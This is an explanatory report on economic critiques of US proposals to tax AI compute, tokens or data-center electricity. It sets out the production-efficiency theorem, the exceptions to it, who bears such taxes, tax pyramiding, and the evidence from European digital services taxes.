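# Economic critiques of taxing AI compute as an intermediate input

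## What is a compute tax, and why does it matter that businesses buy most compute?

A compute tax is a charge on the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), the data centers that hold them, or the processing they do. The idea entered US politics in earnest in 2026. By June, as Roll Call reported in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), some progressives were floating plans ranging from an excise (a tax on a particular good or activity) on data-center energy to a tax on tokens, the small units of text or other data that an AI model processes or produces. In October, the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali published *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalog of options for local, state and federal governments.

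Many economists who study taxation object to a compute tax because businesses buy most compute and use it to make something else, so the tax raises the cost of producing other goods. This objection has little to do with AI. A drug company, for example, might rent processors from a cloud provider solely to screen a million molecules for a new drug. If a tax makes the rental more expensive, the company may screen fewer molecules, fall back on slower laboratory tests, or charge more for the resulting drug. Patients may then end up paying a tax that legislators aimed at AI companies.

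Economists call the rented processor time an intermediate input, meaning something a business buys to produce something else, as a bakery buys flour. Final consumption is what people buy for their own use, such as a chatbot subscription for planning a holiday. Under a value-added tax (VAT), which the United States does not have, businesses charge VAT on their sales and recover the VAT on their purchases. A bakery that pays $10 of tax on flour gets the $10 back, so only final consumption of the bread is taxed. A gross receipts tax takes a percentage of a firm's total sales, with no deduction for costs and no refund to a business customer.

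Economists worry about deadweight loss, the value a tax destroys by changing behavior, beyond the revenue it raises. Suppose a screening run costs a drug company $1,000 and is worth $1,010 to it. If a 3% compute tax raises the cost to $1,030, the company cancels the run. The $10 of value is lost, and the government collects nothing.

That businesses buy most compute is close to true by definition for chips and data-center space, since households do not rent data centers. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud computing services. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* puts hyperscaler spending on data centers at roughly $700 billion for 2026. Even for a personal chatbot, an AI company buys or builds the processing capacity to make its product. Tokens are a more mixed case because individuals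 as well as firms buy AI services, so the business share has to be measured.

### What the tax can fall on

"Compute tax" is a loose phrase in public debate. It can refer to taxes on five different things:

- ownership of chips or data centers, as with an annual property tax on a server hall;
- processing performed, at so many cents per processor-hour;
- electricity that a data center uses;
- revenue that a data center earns;
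- tokens, by number or by sale value (strictly a token tax, since what it measures is the model's work and not the machine's).

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, offers a useful way to sort these. It distinguishes stocks from flows, intermediate from final use, and normal returns from rents.

An ownership tax falls on a stock, which is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the chips a company owns on January 1. The owner owes the tax even on idle chips. The other four taxes fall on flows, which are amounts per period, such as the electricity those chips draw in a month. An operator can reduce these taxes by running the chips less.

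Korinek and Lockwood's support for a token tax depends on whether it falls on intermediate or final use. They describe two stages of AI progress. In the first, human labor loses importance but people remain the main consumers. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most value and absorb a growing share of resources themselves. They think token taxes suit the first stage only if they apply to non-business uses, where they work as a consumption tax and can be collected through existing VAT or sales-tax systems. They reserve compute taxes for the second stage, because taxing AI's capital goods earlier would distort investment. Their primer therefore counts against taxing business use now, though it doesn't reject all taxes on AI.

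The last distinction is between a normal return and economic rent. A normal return is the risk-adjusted return that is just enough to make an investment worthwhile. If investors can get 8% elsewhere at the same risk, 8% is the normal return on a data center. Economic rent is anything above that. If the data center earns 20% because it holds one of the few available grid connections, the extra 12 percentage points are rent. A tax on rent doesn't change the decision to build, but a tax on the normal return can stop a project that was barely worth doing. Korinek and Lockwood concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a high return may only be the reward for a risk that paid off. None of the five tax bases above distinguishes between them; for example, a data center that barely covers its costs owes the same tax per kilowatt-hour as a highly profitable one.

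### Capital to its owner, an input to its renter

A rack of processors is capital to the company that owns it. The owner pays up front and recovers the money over several years, so a tax on the rack or its earnings lowers the return on buying the next one. The same processors are an intermediate input to a drug company that rents time on them, a running cost like reagents and rent. The economic objections to taxing investment and to taxing inputs therefore both apply to the same equipment. Whether a given compute tax acts mainly as a tax on investment or on inputs depends on how much of it the owner can add to the rental price.

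Companies often run AI services in data centers they built themselves instead of renting compute, so there is no sale of compute for a tax authority to observe. This complicates any tax on revenue, and it explains many of the provisions in the American bills.

### The American proposals

The most detailed token tax before the U.S. Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on August 6 with two fellow Democrats. PRIA, a legislation-tracking service, sets out the formula in its summary *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. A company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots) would work out two amounts each year and pay the larger:

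- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed;
- 3% of what it received for AI services, plus certain transactions with affiliated companies.

Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise with unemployment above that. The unemployment measure is U-4, which adds discouraged workers to the usual count.

Under the "larger of" rule, a company that sells all its tokens at market price always pays 3% of its revenue. It pays 2% of the value of its tokens only when they are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. For example, a company that sells $100 million of AI services and processes another $100 million worth of tokens for free users and its own staff would pay $4 million on its tokens, rather than $3 million on its revenue. On PRIA's reading, the tax therefore also covers use that never produces a sale. Casar's office describes the base more narrowly,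 as the tokens companies sell.

Neither account mentions an exemption for business customers. PRIA mentions exclusions only for some research and nonprofit uses. One provision specifically taxes business use. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax use by consumers.

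A summer 2026 white paper from the staff of Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, instead proposes a gross receipts tax on data-center operators at a "low single-digit rate". The plan would also end several tax breaks for new data centers, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed ending that break in a July bill, as Thomson Reuters notes in *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*.

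To deal with companies that use their own data centers, the Finance Committee staff would set a minimum level of receipts for the largest operators. The minimum would be the sum of the year's rent, wages and electricity, part of the cost of buildings and equipment, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. Operators would pay tax on the minimum or on their actual receipts, whichever is greater. The staff suggest applying this rule, for example, to operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets, and to data centers that sell over half their services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Because the minimum includes part of the cost of the assets, the tax on receipts becomes partly a tax on assets for these companies.

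The white paper exempts internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments of businesses that sell no AI or cloud services, and small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler. For all but the largest companies, it also reduces the tax in proportion to the share of equipment from before 2024, so a center with $1 million of 2023 equipment and $4 million of 2025 equipment gets 20% off. A drug company renting from a large cloud provider gets no relief, because the tax does not distinguish between the provider's business customers and anyone else.

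Other federal plans would tax electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an excise tax on data-center energy, scaled so that the largest operators pay the most, according to the news aggregator Particle.news in *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), whose text the Office of Rep. Salinas released in August, would also tax data-center electricity. Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would instead tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies, as Bramwell reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

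Virginia has gone further and enacted one. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028, including on power they generate themselves. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Operators reach that cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady draw of 6.2 gigawatts. Electricity use above that level raises no more money for the state and only changes how operators split the bill. The statute excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access but, again, has no exemption for business use.

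The amount of tax depends heavily on what is taxed. Suppose the drug company rents 300,000 processor-hours at $3 each, and each processor draws one kilowatt, including cooling (all three figures are illustrative). The rental costs $900,000. Virginia's tax on the electricity is $3,300, under 0.4% of the price. A 3% gross receipts tax on the cloud provider would be $27,000. H.R. 10044 would probably collect nothing if the company ran its own screening software on bare processors, because the tax base is foundation models. If the company instead spent the $900,000 on access to a foundation model, the seller would owe $27,000.

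Of these, only Virginia's tax is in force. The House sent H.R. 10044 to two committees, Education and Workforce and Ways and Means, and PRIA lists no floor vote. Wyden released legislative text on October 23, but only as a discussion draft, which the Senate Finance Committee announced in *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress elected in November 2026.

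### What supporters want from the tax

Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before anyone had settled what lawmakers are trying to do. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to critics of the tax, because the strength of their objection to taxing business inputs depends heavily on the tax's aim.

One aim is to replace lost wage taxes. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, Ramzanali notes, so if AI moves income from wages to capital, the economy could grow while the tax base shrinks. The input objection is strongest here, because if the goal is revenue, a tax that raises the same sum with less damage to production is better, and supporters have to show that no such tax is available. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who backs the bill, argues in Casar's announcement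 that if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong, the tax "will raise little revenue". That seems doubtful, because unemployment affects only the rate, and 3% of AI revenue is due even if nobody loses a job.

Another aim of a compute tax is to slow automation, or at least to stop subsidizing it. Bill Gates, quoted in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". The labor-law blog OnLabor describes the price of a token as in effect the wage of machine labor, and notes that an employer owes payroll tax on a worker but can write off the cost of an AI model. (Employers deduct wages too, so the gap lies in the payroll tax and in faster write-offs for equipment.) If the aim is to slow automation, the tax is meant to reduce business use of AI, and a critic who calls that reduction a distortion assumes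 the point in dispute. Korinek and Lockwood say they study taxes as a way to raise revenue and leave aside their use in steering behavior. But a compute tax is poorly targeted at automation, because a molecule screen that puts nobody out of work would bear the same tax as software that replaces a call center. H.R. 10044 takes workforce costs into account only for open-weight models.

Wyden's staff put more weight on local harms: higher power bills, strained water supplies, noise, and the loss of land that might have gone to housing. Standard theory supports taxing such harms, at least in principle, and Korinek and Lockwood list taxes on harms to third parties among the accepted lessons of their field. The case for a particular tax depends on how closely its base follows the harm. Electricity use follows strain on the grid fairly well, while revenue hardly does. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy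 group that supports Wyden's tax, asked his committee to consider adding an energy excise and to tie it to lower household rates.

Virginia's compromise fits the economists' advice well. The state kept its sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment through 2035 but taxed the centers' electricity. *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) interprets this as exempting business inputs while taxing a reasonable proxy for the harm they cause others. It also notes that industry lobbyists asked for essentially this arrangement, and that the exemption costs the state about three times the maximum the new tax can raise. Revenue up to the cap goes into the state's general fund, with no promise of relief for the households whose bills went up.

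Many supporters also want the companies that gain most from AI to contribute. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly presents his bill in those terms in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Ramzanali adds a practical reason to look beyond the ordinary profits tax, which is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on receipts or tokens would collect from them at once. But a company with no profits has to find the money somewhere, and one obvious way is to charge its business customers more.

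## Why does tax theory say not to tax business inputs, and when does the argument fail?

A business that pays more for compute also changes how it works. The drug company might hire more laboratory staff and rent fewer processors. The standard argument against taxing business inputs concerns this change in methods and rests on a theorem that Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971).

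### The production-efficiency theorem

Diamond and Mirrlees proved that production should stay efficient, provided the government sets its taxes on consumers as well as it can. Production is efficient when the economy cannot make more of one good without making less of another or using more inputs. The result wasn't obvious, because governments mostly raise money with taxes that discourage people from buying or working, and economists already knew that once an economy has one such distortion, adding a second can sometimes help.

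The result depends on four conditions:

- Firms compete, and each takes market prices as given.
- Production does not harm or benefit bystanders (economists call such side effects externalities).
- The government can set a separate tax on every good that people buy and on everything they sell, including each type of labor.
- Firms have constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output and competition leaves no pure profit. Failing that, the government takes all pure profit in tax.

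The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the government's best plan leaves the economy inside its production frontier, the limit of what it could make. The economy then has slack.
2. The government slightly lowers the price of something households buy but never sell, such as electricity. Some people gain and nobody loses.
3. A small price change shifts demand only slightly, so the slack covers it. (Lost tax revenue is no obstacle, because the economy can still produce everything the government needs.)
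4. The new plan is better than the supposedly best one, so the best plan must lie on the frontier.

An economy can reach its production frontier only if all firms face the same input prices. Suppose a processor-hour takes $1 of resources to supply but costs a drug company $1.44 after tax. The company will then do $1.30 of laboratory work by hand instead of renting that hour, which wastes 30 cents of resources. Governments should therefore not tax sales between firms.

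Diamond and Mirrlees also give a simpler interpretation. If there are no profits to absorb it, a tax on an input ends up in the price of final goods. The government could raise the same money by taxing final goods directly, without raising prices any further or disrupting production. A tax on final goods would still discourage buying and working. *Optimal Inefficient Production* traces other policies to the theorem, including free trade and equal taxation of different industries.

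### A worked example

Suppose a firm's output is 2√(labor × compute), and a unit of either input costs 1. The cheapest way to make one unit of output uses 0.5 units of each input, for a total cost of 1.

A 44% tax raises the price of compute to 1.44. The firm responds by using 0.6 of labor and about 0.417 of compute, and a unit of output now costs it 1.20. The customer pays 0.20 more, but the government collects only 0.44 × 0.417, or about 0.183. The remaining 0.017 is wasted because the firm uses too little compute and now needs 1.017 of real resources to make what used to take 1.

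A tax of 0.183 on each unit of output would raise the same revenue at a price of 1.183. The firm would keep using 0.5 of each input, and the customer would save 0.017.

| Tax on compute | Price of output | Revenue per unit | Waste per unit | Waste as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.015 | 0.0148 | 0.0001 | 0.7% |
| 21% | 1.100 | 0.0955 | 0.0045 | 4.8% |
| 44% | 1.200 | 0.1833 | 0.0167 | 9.1% |

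The waste grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so going from 21% to 44% nearly quadruples the waste. A low tax therefore wastes very little. At H.R. 10044's base rate of 3%, the waste is under 1% of the revenue. The example leaves out some factors, including tax pyramiding and effects on investment, and the waste would be larger if firms could replace taxed compute more easily.

### Applying the theorem to compute

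The economist Brian Albrecht applies the theorem most directly. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he points out that compute is used for weather forecasting, fraud detection and medical imaging as well as chatbots, so taxing it raises costs across the economy. He calls the tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance.

He also doubts that legislators could define the tax base, because the same processor can train a language model or render a video game. If the law covers only AI, firms will relabel their work, and if it covers all processing, it will tax everything with a chip in it. The theorem is another reason to object to the AI-only tax, which would make the same machine cost more when its owner uses it for AI.

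Albrecht's verdict seems too strong for a 3% tax, since such a tax wastes little in the example above. It fits better with what he says about more ambitious plans. Compute is a narrow base, so a tax meant to fund generous payments to everyone would need a very high rate, and the waste would rise much faster than the revenue. He accepts that a tax on AI services that exempts businesses would avoid the problem, but says this is just a sales tax.

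Korinek and Lockwood cite the same theorem when they recommend exempting business use. They are less absolute, and keep compute taxes as a secondary option while people are still the main consumers, in case something limits how much a government can raise by taxing consumption.

### When the income tax can't tell workers apart

The condition about separate taxes is the least realistic of the four. Income tax depends mostly on how much people earn, not on their occupation, so a call-center agent and a nurse on the same salary owe about the same. If automation cuts the agent's pay, the government can't easily lower taxes for call-center agents alone.

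*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) finds that a government in this position should tax robots at least a little. The tax raises demand for the workers whom robots replace, which narrows pay gaps before the income tax applies. The waste from a very small tax is close to zero because it grows with the square of the rate, while the effect on pay grows roughly in proportion to the rate.

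The best tax rate in Costinot and Werning's analysis depends mainly on how robots change wages at each level of income. One of the studies they drew on found that each additional robot per thousand US workers between 1990 and 2007 lowered wages by about 0.4%. They arrive at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, as Dizikes reports in *Should we tax robots?* (2022). The best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising, because each extra robot then has less effect on wages. Costinot and Werning also find that technological progress remains welcome despite the government's limited tools, so their result does not support stopping automation.

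The 3% charge in H.R. 10044 falls inside their range, but that gives it little support because their estimate is for industrial robots, which have a measured effect on pay. A comparable figure for compute would need an estimate of how much an extra dollar of compute changes pay.

In the model in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017), a robot tax should last only as long as today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still working. Once they retire, the best robot tax is zero, because younger people can choose their skills knowing what machines can do. According to the summary of the journal version (Rebelo, Guerreiro and Teles, 2022), taxing robots and making the current income tax more progressive would reduce inequality, but with a substantial loss of efficiency, and a redesigned income tax would reduce inequality with a smaller loss.

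AI may also differ from robots in whose pay it lowers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, model an economy with manual and cognitive workers in which AI competes mainly with the cognitive ones. At first, redistribution is limited because well-paid cognitive workers may work less if they are taxed heavily. AI lowers their pay relative to manual workers' pay, which makes redistribution easier, so the best policy is to subsidize AI. This reverses when AI has reduced cognitive pay so far that these workers start to consider manual jobs. The government should then tax AI and subsidize traditional machinery, even if it pays everyone a basic income. The model gives the direction of the policy but no rate, and it shows that limited tax tools can justify subsidizing AI as well as taxing it.

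In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask the broader question of when a government should push innovation toward technologies that raise demand for workers. Robot taxes are one application. Steering is worth more when the safety net is an inefficient way of helping people, because it then takes the safety net's place. As machines make labor less valuable, the value of steering rises at first, but it falls once supporting wages has too little left to gain. Redistribution then becomes the better policy.

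Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), who also modeled cognitive and manual workers, survey that later stage in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They argue that once AI can do every essential task, the scarce factor will be the physical capital it runs on, such as compute and robots, and most income will go to the owners of that capital. Lastingly reducing inequality would then require spreading ownership of the capital or taxing the income from it. But their framework deliberately leaves out how people save and how markets work, so it can't show how much investment such taxes would discourage.

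### Harms and spillovers

The theorem is about how to raise revenue, not whether AI should be slowed. Albrecht himself agrees that a compute tax would slow automation, and he quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calling it a "sensible policy lever" for that purpose. If AI use harms bystanders, a tax equal to the harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, makes the economy more efficient because users then pay for the harm they cause.

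Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that layoffs cause a harm of this kind, because laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves a firm $70. The laid-off worker replaces 30% of the lost pay from other sources, so their income falls by $70. They used to spend half of every dollar on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the firm is one of ten equal competitors, it bears only $3.50 of that loss and its rivals bear the rest.

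Each further task is harder to automate than the last. A firm keeps going until the difficulty of the next task costs it $66.50, which is the $70 saving minus its own $3.50 loss. If the ten firms could act together, they would stop at $35. They therefore automate nearly twice as much as is best for them as a group, even though they all see the problem coming. More competition increases this excess automation, and a monopolist would avoid it entirely. The corrective tax per task is ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the industry's lost sales per automated task and N is the number of firms, which gives $31.50 here. Neither a capital income tax nor a universal basic income helps in the model, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task.

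The baseline model holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and find that the problem shrinks or starts later but doesn't go away. A bigger weakness is that the paper's welfare measures include profits and wages but not buyers' gains from lower prices. Output stays the same when firms automate, so lower spending means lower prices, which hurt the firms but help anyone who still buys the product. Some of the apparent waste is therefore a transfer to customers.

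Even if the argument is right, it supports a tax on replacing workers rather than a tax on compute. The corrective tax in the example is also much larger, at more than the $30 that the AI costs, while a 3% tax on the AI would add 90 cents.

Other harms have the same problem of fit. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, favor AI taxes in principle but want each one matched to a particular harm. In their electricity example, utilities build capacity for the demand they expect from data centers, and households may have to cover part of the cost if that demand doesn't arrive. A tax on electricity use does little about this, whereas a tax on reserved capacity would encourage operators to ask only for what they need. Ohio's regulator dealt with the problem without a tax, by making large data centers pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. Faivre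 and Cen think taxation may not suit some harms at all, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

They also count catastrophic risk among AI's possible external costs. That risk could in principle justify a much larger tax than any local harm, but processor-hours are a poor measure of danger. A developer training a model that could help someone build a weapon would pay the same per hour as a weather service. A tax on all compute would have to be high to change the developer's plans, and the weather service would pay it too.

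External effects can also be good, so Albrecht argues that the right tax on compute might be negative. Chipmakers may get better at making chips as they make more of them, and if other firms learn from that experience, each sale helps people who aren't part of it. Compute may also resemble steam or electricity, whose makers captured little of the value of the inventions that others built on them. But Albrecht notes that much of the learning may stay inside Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, which would then already profit from it and need no subsidy. He is also skeptical of arguments from externalities in general, because people can invoke them for almost anything.

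A government can address each of these effects separately, though, without adding them into a single number. It can charge for grid capacity, restrict dangerous training runs and subsidize research at the same time. A uniform tax on compute lacks that flexibility, which seems a better objection to it than the claim that AI's side effects are good on balance.

### Untaxed profits

Diamond and Mirrlees assume that no profits go untaxed, because profits link the prices firms pay to the income households receive. When an input becomes more expensive, the firms' owners may lose income, and a tax on final goods can't target that income. A government that can't tax pure profits directly may be able to capture some of them by taxing inputs, which can justify a little waste in production.

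The correction usually favors a higher tax. Korinek and Lockwood show this for a government that has to tax rents and the normal return on capital at the same rate because it can't tell them apart. If the government also can't raise all the revenue it wants by taxing consumption, rents increase the best tax rate on capital, because the revenue from them partly makes up for the investment lost to taxing the normal return. The effect is stronger when rents are a larger share of income and belong to fewer people.

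This is probably the most useful exception for supporters of a compute tax, since the AI industry may well earn large rents from scarce chips and grid connections. But it only applies if the tax comes out of those rents. A company with market power may instead pass the tax on to its customers, and if its prices are already above cost, those customers are using too little compute. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the rents of compute producers directly where a government can identify them.

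### Emergency revenue

The theorem also assumes that the government has good taxes available. Suppose AI replaced a large share of workers within a few years. Wage tax revenue would collapse just as spending on benefits jumped, and a government with large debts might face a crisis before economic growth could rescue it. It might already have raised its VAT until sales moved to the black market, its land tax until falling land prices threatened the banks, and its profits tax as far as evasion allowed. A temporary compute tax could then be better than a default, despite the waste Albrecht describes. His argument compares taxes in normal times and doesn't cover this case. The threat of companies moving abroad is also weaker in an emergency, because data centers take years to move.

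The United States is far from exhausting its other options, since it has no VAT. Filling a $1 trillion gap by taxing the hyperscalers' $700 billion of data-center spending would also require a rate of about 143%, even if the tax didn't reduce that spending. At that rate, the waste in the worked example would be more than a fifth of the revenue. But if AI had replaced that many workers, the economy would presumably spend far more on compute than it does today, so the required rate would be lower.

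## Who would pay, and what would happen to investment and innovation?

A data center can send a compute tax to the government and end up no poorer for it, if its customers pay enough extra. Economists use the term tax incidence for who ends up poorer because of a tax, whoever sends the payment. Pass-through is the share of the tax that shows up in the price buyers pay. In a competitive market it follows a simple formula:

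pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. (Demand falls as the price rises, so its elasticity is negative, but the formula omits the minus sign.) The side of the market that can adjust less bears more of the tax.

In the short run, the owners of compute can hardly change how much they supply. Chips and power are scarce, so owners can't expand quickly, and they won't switch off processors they have already bought because of a 3% tax. If the supply elasticity is 0.25 and the demand elasticity is 1, pass-through is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. If the drug company rents processors at $3 an hour, a 3% tax is 9 cents, of which the company pays about 2 cents and the owner about 7.

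Over several years, owners can change how many data centers they build. Investors stop building when they expect less than a normal return, and the resulting shortage raises rental prices until the return recovers. With a supply elasticity of 4, pass-through rises to 80%, so the drug company pays about 7 of the 9 cents.

These supply figures are only illustrative, but there is some evidence on demand. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 for language models, based on how usage shifts between providers of the same model. Demand for AI as a whole is probably less sensitive to price, so users would pay more of the tax.

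Supporters who want AI companies to bear the tax are therefore most likely to get that result while chips are scarce. Even then, data-center owners who keep less of each rental payment will bid less for chips and land, so part of the burden shifts to chipmakers and landowners.

A company with market power may pass on less or more than the full amount of a tax. With a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit, a monopolist passes on half of a cost increase. If demand instead has a constant elasticity of 3, the monopolist charges 1.5 times its unit cost, so each extra dollar of cost adds $1.50 to the price. A percentage tax on revenue can leave the price unchanged. If supplying another unit costs nothing, the seller sets the price that maximizes revenue, and that same price maximizes the 97% it keeps after a 3% tax. This case fits a search engine selling advertisements better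 than an AI company, which uses chip time and electricity for every answer.

### From the data center to the customer

Suppose a data center owes $3 of tax on $100 of processing that it rents to a model company. The model company supplies a software firm, which supplies the final customer, and each business passes on 80% of its extra cost. The data center bears 60 cents of the tax, the model company 48 cents, the software firm 38 cents and the customer $1.54.

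People ultimately bear the businesses' shares of the tax too. *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (Hebous and Klemm, 2026) makes this point about AI taxes in general. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects many of those people to be workers. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), he argues that taxing AI's equipment reduces investment, which slows productivity growth and eventually lowers wages.

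In this example only the data center owes tax. If every business in the chain owes tax on its full sales, the result is tax pyramiding, where later businesses pay tax on earlier businesses' tax. Here each of the three adds 100 of value, pays 3% and adds the whole tax to its price:

| Business | Purchases | Value added | Tax at 3% | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 0 | 100 | 3.00 | 103.00 |
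| Model company | 103.00 | 100 | 6.09 | 209.09 |
| Software firm | 209.09 | 100 | 9.27 | 318.36 |

The total tax is 18.36, or 6.1% of the 300 in value. A single company that did all three jobs would make one sale of 300 and pay 9, or 3%. The tax therefore rewards firms for merging, or for doing work themselves that a specialist would do better. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes taxes on business inputs, makes this complaint about taxes on digital services, since a small seller can't build its own search engine or booking portal. A hyperscaler, unlike most of its customers, can own the whole chain in the table.

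The American proposals would pyramid less than the table suggests. Wyden's tax would fall only on data-center operators, so it would mostly apply once, although an operator that rents space from another might pay twice. H.R. 10044 would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to foundation models, so the model company and the software firm might both owe it.

Both plans include rules meant to keep integrated companies from avoiding the tax. H.R. 10044 counts certain transactions between affiliates as receipts, so a model company can't avoid the tax just by supplying its own software arm. Under Wyden's minimum level of receipts, a company that uses its own data center owes about what a separate data center would. These rules remove the reward for merging by taxing the integrated company rather than refunding the specialists, so business inputs still bear the tax.

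### Evidence from taxes on digital revenue

Virginia's electricity tax began only in July 2026, so most evidence on who pays comes from taxes on other digital businesses. The closest analogue is the digital services tax, which several European countries charge on large technology companies' revenue from services such as online marketplaces and advertising. Like a compute tax, it allows no deduction for costs and gives business customers no refund.

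In *Navigating the Amazon*, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) studied the fees Amazon charges other sellers to store, pack and deliver their goods. They compared France, Italy, Spain and the UK, which introduced taxes of 2% or 3%, with Germany, which didn't. In most of the four countries with a tax, Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax.

Langenmayr and Muddasani then checked whether shoppers paid more, by comparing products sold by outside firms through Amazon with identical products sold by Amazon itself, to which the tax didn't apply. In their 2025 draft, the outside firms' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6%. In France, Spain and the UK, the extra amount shoppers paid was 1.1 to 2.7 times what Amazon owed in tax, perhaps because sellers rounded their prices up or because Amazon raised other fees too. In Italy, Amazon seems to have absorbed part of the tax. Book prices didn't rise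 in France and Spain, where the law fixes the prices of new books, which makes it more likely that the tax caused the other price increases.

An earlier study, *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021), found less pass-through. It examined two Amazon fee increases that affected only some products and found that sellers passed about 45% of the increase on to consumers. Competition from products without the increase may have held prices down, and a tax on every provider would leave less of that competition.

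Advertisers seem to pay as well. *Global Spillovers of Taxation in the Online Advertising Market* (2020) finds that when a country raised the corporate tax rate on Facebook, advertising prices there responded strongly, even though that tax falls on profit. Google adds a surcharge of 2% to advertisers' bills in the UK and 5% in Austria, the same rates as those countries' digital services taxes.

Similar taxes have appeared in American states. Lindholm and Frieden (2023), in *State Digital Services Taxes*, describe them as a new version of the old mistake of charging sales tax on business inputs. They work for the Council On State Taxation, a business group, and base their argument on how the tax is structured rather than on measured harm.

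All of this is reasoning by analogy. AI customers can switch models more easily than a seller can leave Amazon, but switching won't help if every provider owes the tax. Theory and the European experience suggest that customers would eventually bear most of a broad compute tax.

### Would data centers still be worth building?

Critics also warn that the tax could wipe out data centers' profits. In *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, Michel (2026) considers a hypothetical data center that cost $1 billion and earns $220 million a year in revenue, 15% of which ($33 million) is profit. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. Other taxes already take 80% of the profit in Santa Clara County, California, so the total there would reach 100%. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the total would rise from 24% to 44%. If the profit margin were 10%,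 the total would exceed 100% in four of the 12 places Michel examines.

The share of net income that a receipts tax takes equals the tax rate divided by the profit margin. The Tax Foundation article *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, shows that a 4% receipts tax takes 40% of a company's net income at a 10% margin and 200% at a 2% margin.

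Michel's calculation concerns AI infrastructure directly, but it assumes that the operator can't raise prices at all. That assumption is reasonable for an operator locked into fixed-price contracts, but not for the industry over a decade. It is also hard to reconcile with the warning that compute taxes raise prices throughout the economy, because a dollar of tax that customers pay doesn't also come out of the operator's profit. If the operator passes on 80% of the tax, it bears only $1.3 million, or 4% of its profit. Businesses can also usually deduct such taxes from their taxable income.

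The Tax Foundation's own estimate, by Lautz and his colleagues, is that Senator Warner's bill to end immediate write-offs for many AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. The revenue would come mostly from collecting tax earlier, and would turn negative by the eighth year. The bill is not a compute tax, but the estimate suggests that a modest tax increase on data centers need not do much damage to the overall economy.

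A very high tax would be different. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper by Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), models the US economy with AI as a separate kind of capital. They raised the tax on income from AI capital from 27% to about 92%, the rate that brings in the most revenue, and paid the proceeds out equally to everyone. In the model, the stock of AI capital fell by 63% and output by 1.83%. Payments to households rose only from 2.9% to 3.4% of the average worker's income, or by roughly $300 a year.

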